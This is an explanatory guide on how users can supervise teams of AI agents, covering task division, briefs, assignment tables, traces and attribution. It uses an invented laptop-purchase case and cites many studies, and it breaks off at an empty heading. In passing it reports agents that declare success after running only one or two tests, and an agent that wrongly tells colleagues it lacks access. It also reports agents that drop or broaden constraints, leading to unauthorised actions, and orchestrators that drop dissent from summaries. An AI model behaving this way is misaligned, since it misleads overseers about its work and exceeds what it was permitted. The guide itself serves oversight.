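# Supervising several AI agents at once: what users need to know about tasks, responsibility, failures and conflicts

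## What changes when several agents share one task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a company's email. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use". The agent works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, looking at the result and adjusting the plan, until the task is done or it needs an answer from a person.

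A multi-agent system consists of several such agents working on one task, each with its own instructions and its own context (the text a model is given to produce its next step). The user is the person who sets the task and supervises the agents, whether or not that person built the system. In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, while worker agents each carry out one part. A worker's written assignment is its brief, which ideally covers the goal, the inputs, the limits and how to tell when the work is done. A handoff occurs when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The trace is the time-ordered record of what each agent received, produced and did with its tools. Anthropic calls a worker a "subagent" in its products, and some researchers call the orchestrator a "supervisor" or "manager" agent.

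### An invented case: 40 laptops

A firm needs 40 laptops and hands the purchase to an orchestrator with four workers. A price agent collects quotes, a terms agent reads the vendors' conditions, an analyst compares the offers and a reviewer checks the comparison. The firm cannot reclaim sales tax, so its real cost is the price including tax.

The price agent reports 900 euros per laptop from vendor X and 1,000 euros from vendor Y, but only Y's price includes the 20% tax. The terms agent notes that X comes to 1,080 euros with tax. The orchestrator condenses the two reports into a summary for the analyst and drops the note. The analyst works from the summary, the reviewer raises no objection, and the user receives a recommendation to buy from X because it is 4,000 euros cheaper, when it is actually 3,200 euros more expensive.

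| | Vendor X | Vendor Y |
| :- | -: | -: |
| One laptop, as reported | €900 | €1,000 |
| One laptop, with tax | €1,080 | €1,000 |
| 40 laptops, as reported | €36,000 | €40,000 |
| 40 laptops, with tax | €43,200 | €40,000 |

No program crashed and no agent reported a problem. The correct price was in the terms agent's report, but the user had no particular reason to look there.

### Three common arrangements

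The laptop system has a central orchestrator. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agent behaviour, counts this design among the most widely used in practice. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the orchestrator is the conversation the user types into. It delegates by writing a task message for a worker. An ordinary worker starts with that message and the project's standing instructions, but not the user's conversation. A special kind of worker, called a "fork", does inherit the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the worker searches and reads in its own context and returns only a summary.

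While a worker runs in the background, the user sees a row for it in a panel below the prompt. If the worker succeeds, the row disappears immediately, and for 30 seconds a hint points to a list where the user can open the full transcript. The transcript stays in a separate file for 30 days by default, but the user has to know to look there. Workers can also start their own workers, by default up to three layers deep. In an interactive terminal session, only the top worker's summary comes back to the user.

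A fixed sequence has no orchestrator making choices along the way. Each agent processes the task in turn and passes its output to the next, as in the sequential workflows of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. The Python version shows only the last agent's output by default, and the developer has to switch the earlier ones on. In Microsoft's sample code, a writer agent drafts a slogan for a cheap electric bicycle and a reviewer agent comments on it, but the program prints only the reviewer's praise and never the slogan. Defaults vary from product to product. On a Microsoft help forum, Lalonde (2026), in *Sequential workflow in Foundry*, had the opposite problem and asked how to show people only the last of three agents' replies.

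Agents can also work as peers that message each other. *From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully decentralised form in which users and agents share the work and no agent supervises. The experimental "agent teams" in Claude Code combine a lead agent with teammates that message one another directly, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. Each agent has a mailbox, and teammates can claim tasks from a shared list. By default, the user sees the teammates listed in a panel and has to open a teammate's transcript to read it, but an optional display gives each one its own pane. Once the user has enabled the feature, a team can form without the user requesting or confirming it, because a worker that the lead names usually starts as a teammate. Workers and teammates appear in the same panel, so the user may not know which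 arrangement is running.

### Several unrelated sessions at once

The situation is different when agents work on separate tasks, such as repairing a website and drafting a report. The user hands out the jobs and collects the results, and neither agent depends on the other's output. Anthropic suggests choosing between the approaches by asking who coordinates the work, whether the workers need to talk to each other and whether they edit the same files. For independent sessions, Claude Code has an "agent view", a single screen that, according to Anthropic, shows what is running, what needs the user's input and what is done.

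Users have to keep track of several agents whether the agents work separately or share one task. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* presents the screen as a way to avoid juggling terminal tabs and "an overloaded mental ledger" of what to tackle next, and a user with five agents on one task needs a similar record. In both cases, running costs multiply, and agents can conflict if two of them edit the same file. Unrelated sessions do not hand work to each other, so when the website agent goes wrong, the report is unaffected. The distinction is not firm, since Claude can now pass findings between sessions that a user runs separately. A user who relies on this has a multi-agent system, even without having planned one.

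### Why a team is harder to supervise

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists what an agent should make clear to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, what side effects it has had and whether it reached the goal. A single record can cover most of this for one agent, but the user of a team needs it for each agent, and the agents may differ in their roles, permissions and information. Anthropic acknowledges that work spread over subagents is "no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions".

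Errors can pass from one agent to the next. Schömbs and colleagues imagine an online seller whose pricing agent misreads a competitor's discount and cuts prices. A negotiation agent then offers buyers even steeper discounts, while a sales agent advertises the wrong prices. Both act reasonably on the information they received. A single agent can also build on its own mistakes, but in the laptop case, one that had read both the quote and the tax note would at least have had both in its context when it compared the vendors. The analyst never received the note, and careful arithmetic could not have made up for the missing information.

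The final answer also does not show which agents contributed to it. The firm's user reads one recommendation in one style and cannot tell that the price came from one agent and the comparison from another, or that a terms agent took part at all. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) observes that most systems present a final answer or at best a linear plan, and leave the intermediate states opaque. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) goes further, claiming that users of most deployed systems do not know that an orchestrator exists, and that the orchestrator filters or edits messages without attribution. The paper offers this as background to its experiments, and it does not apply to Claude Code, where the user talks to the orchestrator directly. Even if the firm's user had known about the orchestrator, they would not have known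 what it had left out.

Agents may also disagree with each other without the user seeing it. When a user works with one agent, any conflict is between the two of them, so the user has a chance of noticing it. In the laptop case, two workers reported different prices for X, 900 and 1,080 euros, and a summary omitted the difference before anyone treated it as a disagreement. Schömbs and colleagues point out that leaving such conflicts to the orchestrator saves the user work but takes away some of their control. Their conceptual paper reasons from the design of existing tools and did not test these effects on users.

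### The picture of a team

*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of how people understand multi-agent systems. It is based on interviews with 13 Microsoft employees who had built such systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included a walkthrough of a tool the participant had used.

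Many participants pictured a team of specialists, such as a product manager and an engineer, each with particular skills and tools. One participant, who had less than a year of professional experience, offered three other comparisons: a construction site with a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter; a front office that serves the customer while a back office works out of view; and a personal shopper who consults one shop after another. Since those three came from a single person, the team comparison is much better supported. A few participants instead pictured software components, small functions with one input and a predictable output.

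Participants in the study by Naik and colleagues described several problems with using multiple agents. One said that agents made false statements or lost track of the context, and that these errors carried over into the next agent's work. Two mentioned agents that kept repeating a cycle, adding little or nothing, until somebody noticed. Others found that each additional agent multiplied the possible paths through a task, and the paper reports a need for fixed checkpoints where a person can step in. Participants also wanted to see how agents influenced one another, a topic that *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of transparency, also addresses. Naik and colleagues cite only one or two people for each problem, so their study shows that these problems happen but not how often, least of all with newer models. All 13 participants worked for one company, and their experience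 was with prototypes or internal tools.

Like members of a human team, agents can have separate instructions, tools and permissions, but the comparison is misleading about expertise. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user-defined worker in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it, so an "analyst" and a "reviewer" may be one model under two sets of instructions. If both approve a figure, that is probably weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different training, because both agents may be prone to the same mistakes.

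The picture also suggests shared knowledge that may not exist. A human reviewer in the same office might well have heard about the tax, or asked. A worker agent works from its brief, its standing instructions and whatever it finds with its tools. In Claude Code, ordinary workers also lack the tool for asking the user a question.

Names and characters can make matters worse. Schömbs and colleagues imagine a cheerful sales agent called Piggy and a strategist called Paul. The user trusts Paul with account details, although Piggy was the agent designed to handle them securely. This is a thought experiment, and they note that controlled studies of such effects in multi-agent systems are scarce. Job titles can also mislead users, because calling an agent a "reviewer" describes its assigned task but gives little indication of how well it performs. Thinking of agents as software components avoids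 this mistake but leads users to expect consistent output, when the same brief can produce different output on two runs.

### How large the teams have become

Most users will work with small groups of agents. Anthropic advises starting with three to five teammates, and by default Claude Code does not start another worker while 20 are running. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a group of sixteen Claude agents as the largest public case of several agents writing code together known as of May 2026. The group built a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

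Four months later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years, with a group on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents ran for about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages, an average of eight or nine a second, which is too fast for anyone to read. To carry ideas between groups, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to condense each group's most useful insights, then worked the results into new prompts. They could supervise through summaries because a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, which it can't do for a recommendation to buy laptops. Turning the proof into a version that a computer could check took a further 17 hours of work.

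## Dividing the work and knowing who has which task

Before splitting a job, the user should decide whether it needs several agents, since a team costs more to run and is harder to supervise. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) estimates that a team typically uses three to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that vendors bill for) as one agent doing an equivalent task. Anthropic recommends a team in three situations: when one part of the job would fill an agent's context with material the other parts don't need, when parts can run at the same time, and when a single agent would have too many tools or conflicting instructions. If a team is justified, the user or the orchestrator splits the job, maps which parts depend on others, writes the briefs and checks the plan before any agent starts.

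### When a team is worth using

Teams of agents do particularly well at wide searches. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split up the question and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, step by step, and failed. However, Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, so much of the advantage may come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

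*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on comparable computing budgets, in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test. In financial analysis, average success rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with an orchestrator, a relative gain of 80.8%. In a planning test based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the item. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting, which was the only step that needed doing. The differences were small on common office tasks.

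Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, with six mostly small models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. The team of agents did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and service area and tied in the other. The rule predicted a benefit in two of these combinations, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. The orchestrator in this system planned without seeing the descriptions of the tools that only its database agent could use, so the result is stronger evidence against this design than against teams in general. Still, the result makes the 45% rule a poor guide outside the tests that produced it.

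*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on programming. On randomly drawn tasks, letting agents delegate raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points across three generations of OpenAI's GPT Sol models, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so nobody could detect a gain of this size from a single job. On 16 hard tasks, which involved rebuilding an existing program, using a team with GPT-5.6 Sol added 8.8 points and raised the cost by 275%. Telling a single agent to try out the original program first gained 6.7 of those points and raised the cost by 50%. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the team's gain shrank to 2.8 points and the instruction no longer helped.

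Many reports of large gains from using agent teams compare the team with one model answering once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons of this kind in which the team won. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts, for example by answering five times and taking a majority vote. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that one agent matched or beat teams on questions that chain several facts together when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. Letting software design the team does not seem to help either. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, report that automatically designed teams did worse than repeated attempts by one model and cost up to ten times as much.

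Other studies found that dividing the work helped on some tasks. In *BusMA* (2026), a team beat a single agent with the same model and tools on 10 of 12 tasks, by an average of 5.8 points. The gain was 18.5 points on a number puzzle whose intermediate steps the agents could check, but the team did slightly worse on some visual puzzles. The developers were testing their own system, with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that adding a planner raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 6.8 points on business software where tasks often involve records that depend on each other. On another platform the single agent did slightly better, and it cost less overall.

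A team therefore makes most sense for a job with many independent parts, or one whose intermediate results the agents can check. A job involving two laptop vendors hardly fits that description, and the firm would have had a better case for using a team if there had been 30 vendors.

### Splitting the job and mapping what depends on what

Businesses often divide work among agents as they divide it among staff. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes companies that give every department or type of problem its own agent until the system copies the organisation chart. In its comparisons across several of these companies, a single agent that loaded specialist instructions as needed often did better than the group of specialist agents. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the same article, lists some of the reasons: each handoff is a summary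 that loses detail, agents overlap without a clear owner, and each department tests its own part while nobody measures the whole system.

In January 2026, Anthropic advised splitting work by context, so that information needed together stays with one agent. In one of its experiments, agents assigned to planning, implementing, testing and reviewing used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The laptop job has a similar weakness because the firm split it by type of work, with one agent for prices and another for conditions. If the firm had assigned one agent to each vendor, the agent for X would have seen both the 900 euro quote and the tax clause. The two vendor agents would still have needed a common price format, but the orchestrator would not have had to match each price with its conditions.

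The next step is to work out which parts need the results of others. Lyu and colleagues compared a team of agents with a single agent on two sets of programming tasks that differ in this respect. In one set, the tests checked each module separately, and after five minutes the team had passed 47.2% of them and the single agent 16.9%. The team had no early lead in the other set, where the tests ran the whole program. Nothing worked until the main agent had written the file connecting the modules, and it wrote that file later than the single agent did. A plan that lists only the parallel parts can therefore leave out the piece the result depends on.

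In the laptop job, the price agent and the terms agent can work at the same time. The analyst needs both reports, and the reviewer needs the analyst's comparison and the original quotes. If the analyst started as soon as the prices arrived, it would finish sooner, but its figures might not be comparable. The map should also show where two agents would change the same file, because those agents need separate copies or a fixed order.

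### Writing the briefs

In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent could at first give workers short, vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe these four elements as a contract and include a budget in the boundaries.

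The lead agent also needed rules about how many workers and tool calls to use, because early versions started 50 workers for simple queries. Anthropic's instructions suggest one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research. Using four workers to compare two laptop vendors is at the upper end of the suggested range.

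Simon Willison, a software developer, has published a brief that Claude Code wrote for a search worker. Claude Code told the worker to find the code that displays differences between versions of a text, listed four things to look for, and named the folders and keywords to try. It set no output format, and its only standard of completion was to search thoroughly. The worker was an Explore agent, a built-in type that Anthropic gives read-only tools, so it could not have edited a file even if instructed to. A user who reads only the brief will not see such permissions.

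Whoever writes the briefs also has to know what each worker can do. In the customer service team, the orchestrator lacked that information. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Some of the deviations may have been sensible corrections, since the database agent did know the tools, but a user relying on the orders would have misunderstood what changed. In their longest runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fuller instruction that required the main agent to give every worker the files it owned, the behaviour to reproduce and a way to verify it, and to require a test before the worker reported back.

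### The assignment table

A user should be able to see the whole division of labour in one place before the agents start. For each agent, the assignment table gives the goal, the inputs, the output, the test of completion, the permissions, what the agent waits for and who checks its work. The firm's plan for the laptops would have looked like this:

| Agent | Orchestrator | Price agent | Terms agent | Analyst | Reviewer |
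| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Goal | Recommend a vendor for 40 laptops | Collect quotes from X and Y | Read both vendors' conditions | Find the cheaper offer | Check the comparison |
| Inputs | User's request, workers' reports | Vendors' quotes | Vendors' conditions | Orchestrator's summary | Analyst's comparison |
| Output | Summary for the analyst, final recommendation | Price per laptop | List of relevant conditions | Total for each vendor | Approval or objections |
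| Test of completion | User has a recommendation | One price per vendor | Both documents read | Both totals calculated | Arithmetic correct |
| Permissions | Start workers, place no orders | Browse, request quotes | Read only | Edit the spreadsheet | Read only |
| Waits for | All workers | Nothing | Nothing | Price and terms reports | Analyst |
| Checked by | User (recommendation only) | Nobody | Nobody | Reviewer | Nobody |

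Every agent could pass its test while the firm chose the wrong vendor. The price agent delivered one price per vendor, the terms agent read both documents, and the analyst multiplied correctly. But the plan didn't require all prices to include tax. Checking whether two prices are comparable requires looking at them together, so an agent that only records each quote accurately has no reason to raise the problem. The terms agent did mention the tax, but its task ended with listing the conditions, and nobody was assigned to make sure the prices were comparable.

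The line needs an owner, and the analyst is the natural choice. Its test of completion would become "both totals include tax, and the source of each price is attached". It would also need the terms agent's report itself as an input, because the orchestrator's summary may omit what the test requires. If a price arrived without its tax status, the analyst could not finish and would have to ask. The table also shows that nobody checks the orchestrator's summary, although the comparison rests on it. (Naming a checker for each task does not settle who answers for the purchase.)

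A role name reveals little about the task. In the reviewer's column, "Check the comparison" could mean repeating the multiplication, looking for missing costs or opening the vendors' quotes, and only the last two would be likely to expose the error. According to the slides from UT Austin, a separate reviewer has the advantages that it did not make the choices it criticises and that old material does not crowd its context, but isolation is no "magic quality multiplier". For example, a reviewer that receives only the analyst's spreadsheet cannot see the tax clause.

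Anthropic's main concern about agents that check work is that they run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It recommends giving them concrete criteria, such as running every test and reporting all failures, instead of telling them to make sure the work is right. For the laptops, the reviewer's brief might be: "Open both quotes, confirm that each price includes tax, and report any difference from the spreadsheet."

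### Delegation failures between agents with private information

Even with a good plan, information may not reach the agent that needs it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that acted for different people or organisations and held documents, tools and instructions the others could not see. The agents ran in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records and contract negotiations. They identified 20 kinds of failure from the records and sorted them into four groups: discovery and delegation, grounding (acting on mistaken assumptions about what other agents hold, or filing inconsistent records), verification, and conduct.

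The discovery and delegation group contains five failures. In the simplest, a lead agent never contacts another agent that holds material it needs, even though a directory lists that agent. A closely related failure depends on how the assignment is worded. Lead agents contacted others when the assignment named the documents those agents held, but tended not to when they had to discover for themselves what they were missing. In 46 runs, a lead agent in Codex sent no messages and never mentioned the agents in the directory. A brief should therefore name the agent that has each input.

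Delegation without integration means that an agent asks for help but fails to use the answer. In one customer scenario, a coordinator asked a legal specialist for a decision on a discount. The specialist's decision included a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on renewals, but the coordinator never passed the record to the agent responsible for the customer's file, so the final entry lacked those terms. Other coordinators kept asking the same question after being told that the material was unavailable.

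Scope distortion occurs when an agent passes on a task but drops, narrows or broadens a constraint, such as a price ceiling, a renewal cap or a requirement for approval. The next agent may then take an action that nobody authorised. Undiscovered capability occurs when an agent wrongly concludes that it cannot do something. One agent had web access through its command line, but told its colleagues that it had no access after its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests. An agent in Codex with the same kind of access used the command line and found the answer. A table that lists only permissions would not have revealed the problem, so it is worth briefly testing each important tool before launch.

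Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that these failures occur and give no general rates. Software did much of the initial labelling, and people checked the consequential cases. Each product ran with models suited to it, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the product from those of the models. The study also differs from the laptop case, where all the agents work for one firm. According to the researchers' comparison with an earlier list of failures, delegation without integration also occurs in teams with a shared orchestrator, while undiscovered capability has no counterpart there. The lost tax note closely resembles the lost legal record and is probably the more relevant warning for an ordinary user.

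### Checking the plan before launch

The user can check a plan by matching each condition in the original request to an agent's completion test. In the firm's table, "cannot reclaim sales tax" would have had no match. The user can then confirm that another agent or the user will use every output, that agents that need each other's results do not start at the same time, and that no agent can place an order or spend money without approval. If the product does not provide such a table, the user can ask the orchestrator to write one, but should compare it with the briefs the workers receive.

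Editing the plan could make users trust it more than they should. After renaming a task or moving the reviewer to the end, they may feel that the plan is partly their own work, yet they may overlook something missing from it because there is nothing there to edit. The experiments by Kim et al., Lyu et al. and Yang et al. cannot show how strong this effect is, since their agents worked alone or with simulated customers. Approval also applies only to the plan, and the customer service team shows how far agents can depart from an order when they carry it out. A sensible precaution is to write down the conditions of the job before opening the plan, and then check the plan for each one.

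### When the orchestrator reassigns work midway

The approved table can go out of date while the agents work. In the research system that Anthropic described, the lead agent could not steer workers while they ran. It had to wait for each group to finish before starting new workers or revising its strategy. Schmid's *How Agents Manage Other Agents* describes a newer, more flexible pattern in which the main agent can send a running worker further instructions, check its status or stop it. The worker keeps its whole conversation, so its brief becomes the original message plus any later instructions.

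This flexibility allows an orchestrator to rescue a stalled task, but some responsibilities can get lost when the task is reassigned. Suppose the orchestrator stops the terms agent and asks the price agent to read the conditions as well. The new instruction may cover delivery and warranty but omit tax, and the analyst may still be waiting for a report that won't arrive. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw a related problem in teams that grew over time, where adding a specialist often disrupted a division of work that had functioned before.

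The table should therefore show the current assignment next to the approved one, with the time and reason for each change and any unfinished work that the new agent takes over. Users should have to approve a change that gives an agent new permissions, removes a check or alters a condition of the purchase, because the plan they accepted no longer covers it. They do not need to approve every extra search.

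## Recording which agent did what

The assignment table shows what each agent was supposed to do. The user also needs a record of what each agent did, since agents can depart from their instructions and an orchestrator can move tasks between them. A live status display helps while the agents run, but the record must let the user check details afterwards, such as where a price came from.

### What to record for each action

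In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the entries in a trace into agents' actions, such as calling a tool or delegating a task, and the content that went in or came out, such as a quote or a message. They want explicit links between the entries, because the order of events does not show whether one depended on another. In the laptop case, for example, the analyst ran after the terms agent but never saw its report.

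The table below gives the entries a user would need for one action, the orchestrator's summary of the two workers' reports.

| Entry | The orchestrator's summary |
| :- | :- |
| Time and step number | 10:42, step 3 |
| Agent identity and version | Orchestrator, version 2, with the name of its model |
| Input it saw | User's request, price agent's report, terms agent's report |
| Output | Summary for the analyst: X €900, Y €1,000 |
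| Tool calls and results | None |
| Authority | User's request; may start workers, may not place orders |
| Earlier steps it relied on | Step 1, the price agent's report |

The input and the last entry differ because an agent can receive a report without using it. Software can log what an agent received, but according to Wang and colleagues, finding out what influenced the output usually takes a further test, such as rerunning the step without one of the inputs. In a simple case like this one, comparing the reports with the summary is enough. The authority entry matters most when an agent spends money or changes data, because it records who permitted the action.

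### Following one figure back to its source

In step 6, the user receives a recommendation that lists vendor X as 4,000 euros cheaper. Its record points to step 4, where the analyst compared the prices by subtracting 36,000 from 40,000. The 36,000 is 40 times 900, a price from the orchestrator's summary in step 3. The orchestrator took that price from the price agent's report in step 1, and the price agent took it from vendor X's quote. The user can open the quote and see that the price excludes tax.

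This path does not include the terms agent's report, because no part of the final figure came from it. To find the 1,080 euros, the user has to compare what the orchestrator received in step 3 with what it passed on. Tracing only the sources of a figure would not show the contradiction, so the display should also list the reports that an agent received and left out.

### How authorship gets lost

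Agents often work under somebody else's name. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote a mathematical proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The project stored its files in Git, which records who made each set of changes, or commit. Agents produced all 2,778 commits, but Git explicitly marks only 788 (28.4%) as agents' work. The other 1,990 appear under people's names because the early sessions ran on developers' computers and used the Git credentials stored there. The team set up separate accounts and labels for agents only later.

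Companies have the same problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Agents used shared service accounts in 43% of their organisations and worked under people's identities in 31%, and 68% of the organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments.

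Separate accounts do not help if the orchestrator rewrites what the workers wrote, as it did in the laptop recommendation. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes embedding a signal in each agent's text as the agent generates it, so that an investigator could later identify which agent wrote it. However, a figure copied into a new sentence may lose the signal.

Summaries also tend to leave out dissent, as happened with the terms agent's note. A reviewer's objection could be lost the same way if the orchestrator reported only that the review was complete.

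Finally, many logs record what agents produced but not what they received. For the laptop purchase, such a log would contain the terms agent's report and the orchestrator's summary, but not whether the report reached the orchestrator. The user could not tell whether the orchestrator never received the information or received it and left it out. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that correct identification of the failing step fell from 28% to 16% when the logs lacked inputs.

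### Agent identifiers and commit labels

One remedy is to give every agent its own identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft project on this at NIST, the US standards agency. One aim of the project, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is to trace each action to the agent that performed it, and then to the person who delegated the permission. The price agent would request quotes as an agent acting for the purchasing manager, instead of logging in as the manager.

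According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, companies can do much of this with existing technology such as OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a person grant a program limited access without sharing a password. This is harder for consumer services, because a shop has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves, and an agent with the customer's password may look just like the customer. Work on binding agents' credentials to users' identities is at an early stage. Even a perfect identifier would show only which agent acted and for whom, so the user would still need the agent's inputs to understand why it chose 900 euros.

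Programmers can also label commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) finds that an agent may add itself as co-author, appear as the author or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", while some agents add nothing. Labels can be false. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that in spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code credited the Copilot assistant on commits it had not helped with, even when users had disabled the AI features. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*.

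A cryptographic signature is harder to fake than a label, but it proves only that the commit was signed with a particular key, so an agent that uses a developer's key produces the developer's signature.

Where labels are missing, software can sometimes guess whether an AI wrote the code. *AgenTag* (2026) detected undisclosed AI authorship from the written description of a proposed code change with a score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and adding the other available evidence raised the score to 0.89. Such detection is useful for estimating how much code agents write, but it is a weak basis for blaming anyone for a particular change, and it may not distinguish between two agents that run on the same model.

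### Shared standards for traces

OpenTelemetry is an open project that gives developers common formats for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. If every vendor used these fields, a user could follow a task across several products. The fields for a call to an agent do not record who authorised the call.

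The default settings also leave out most of what the laptop user would need. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because they can be sensitive and expensive to store. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. For systems in regular use, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting a reference in the trace. That seems the better choice for the firm, whose quotes may be confidential.

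OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. They moved to their own repository in June and had no official release by 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post on the blog of the vendor TrueFoundry.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested whether language models could diagnose failures from such traces. They generated artificial runs in which one component chose a wrong reference early on and the error surfaced several steps later. Given only the fields that fit the standard, five language models detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. With the full trace, the best model found the origin in 97.2% of cases and the worst in 33.8%. Zhu and Pu mapped the fields conservatively, so a developer who switches on the optional content could get better results. Every model's accuracy fell to zero when the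 trace omitted which reference the component had chosen, which is a good reason to record decisions as well as events.

### What developers, users and auditors want to see

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* asked 13 people at a large technology company what transparency should mean in a multi-agent system. All of them had built such a system and used their tools in daily work, so the study's findings about ordinary users and auditors are mostly builders' opinions of what those groups need. The group had the same size and mix of jobs as the group in the earlier Microsoft study of mental models, so the two studies may well share participants and should not count as independent evidence.

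Participants wanted developers to see as much detail as possible. One wanted to know what information an agent has whenever it makes a decision, "because that's where some corruption could happen". Another thought it was too early to show general users any of the inner workings.

They suggested giving users short summaries of what the system is for and how well it works. Two participants also wanted a clear statement of what a tool cannot do, which vendors rarely provide. Another had tried attaching the model's estimate of its own confidence to each reply, and had considered letting people hide replies below a chosen level. A confidence score could have done harm in the laptop case, because the analyst had no reason to doubt its arithmetic.

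Participants who discussed auditing wanted to find out how the agents reached an answer, which data they used and whether they were allowed to use it. They also wanted model cards (documents in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended uses and known weaknesses) and licence checks.

Participants disagreed about the best display. One would show agents that talk to each other as a group chat, where the user can scroll through the messages, and would use a diagram with arrows for a business process. Another objected that a chat isn't necessarily the right interface just because agents talk to each other. In the laptop case, a diagram would make the problem easier to spot, because it could show that the terms agent's report reached the orchestrator but no tax information went on to the analyst, though a chat would be better for reading the exact wording of the note.

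A diagram has to show what happened as well as what was planned. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) presents a toolkit with separate diagrams for the available components, the planned workflow and the actual run. A user who saw only the planned workflow would not know if the orchestrator had reassigned a task or skipped a check.

Participants also disagreed about timing. Some wanted transparency from the start, through published code, model cards and explanations for users. Another observed that developers usually start to think about transparency "when things don't go as expected". Building it in early takes time before anyone knows whether the system is worth having, while adding it after a failure can turn it into damage control. A developer who improves the display after a failure also cannot recover inputs that the system never stored.

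The "catch-22" in the title comes from one participant. Businesses need transparency before they can trust a system and build it into their operations, but early customers first want proof that it works and may not ask for transparency until they depend on it. By then, there may be no usable record of months of work. It would therefore make sense to store the full log from the first day and spend money on good displays later.

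### A record in four layers

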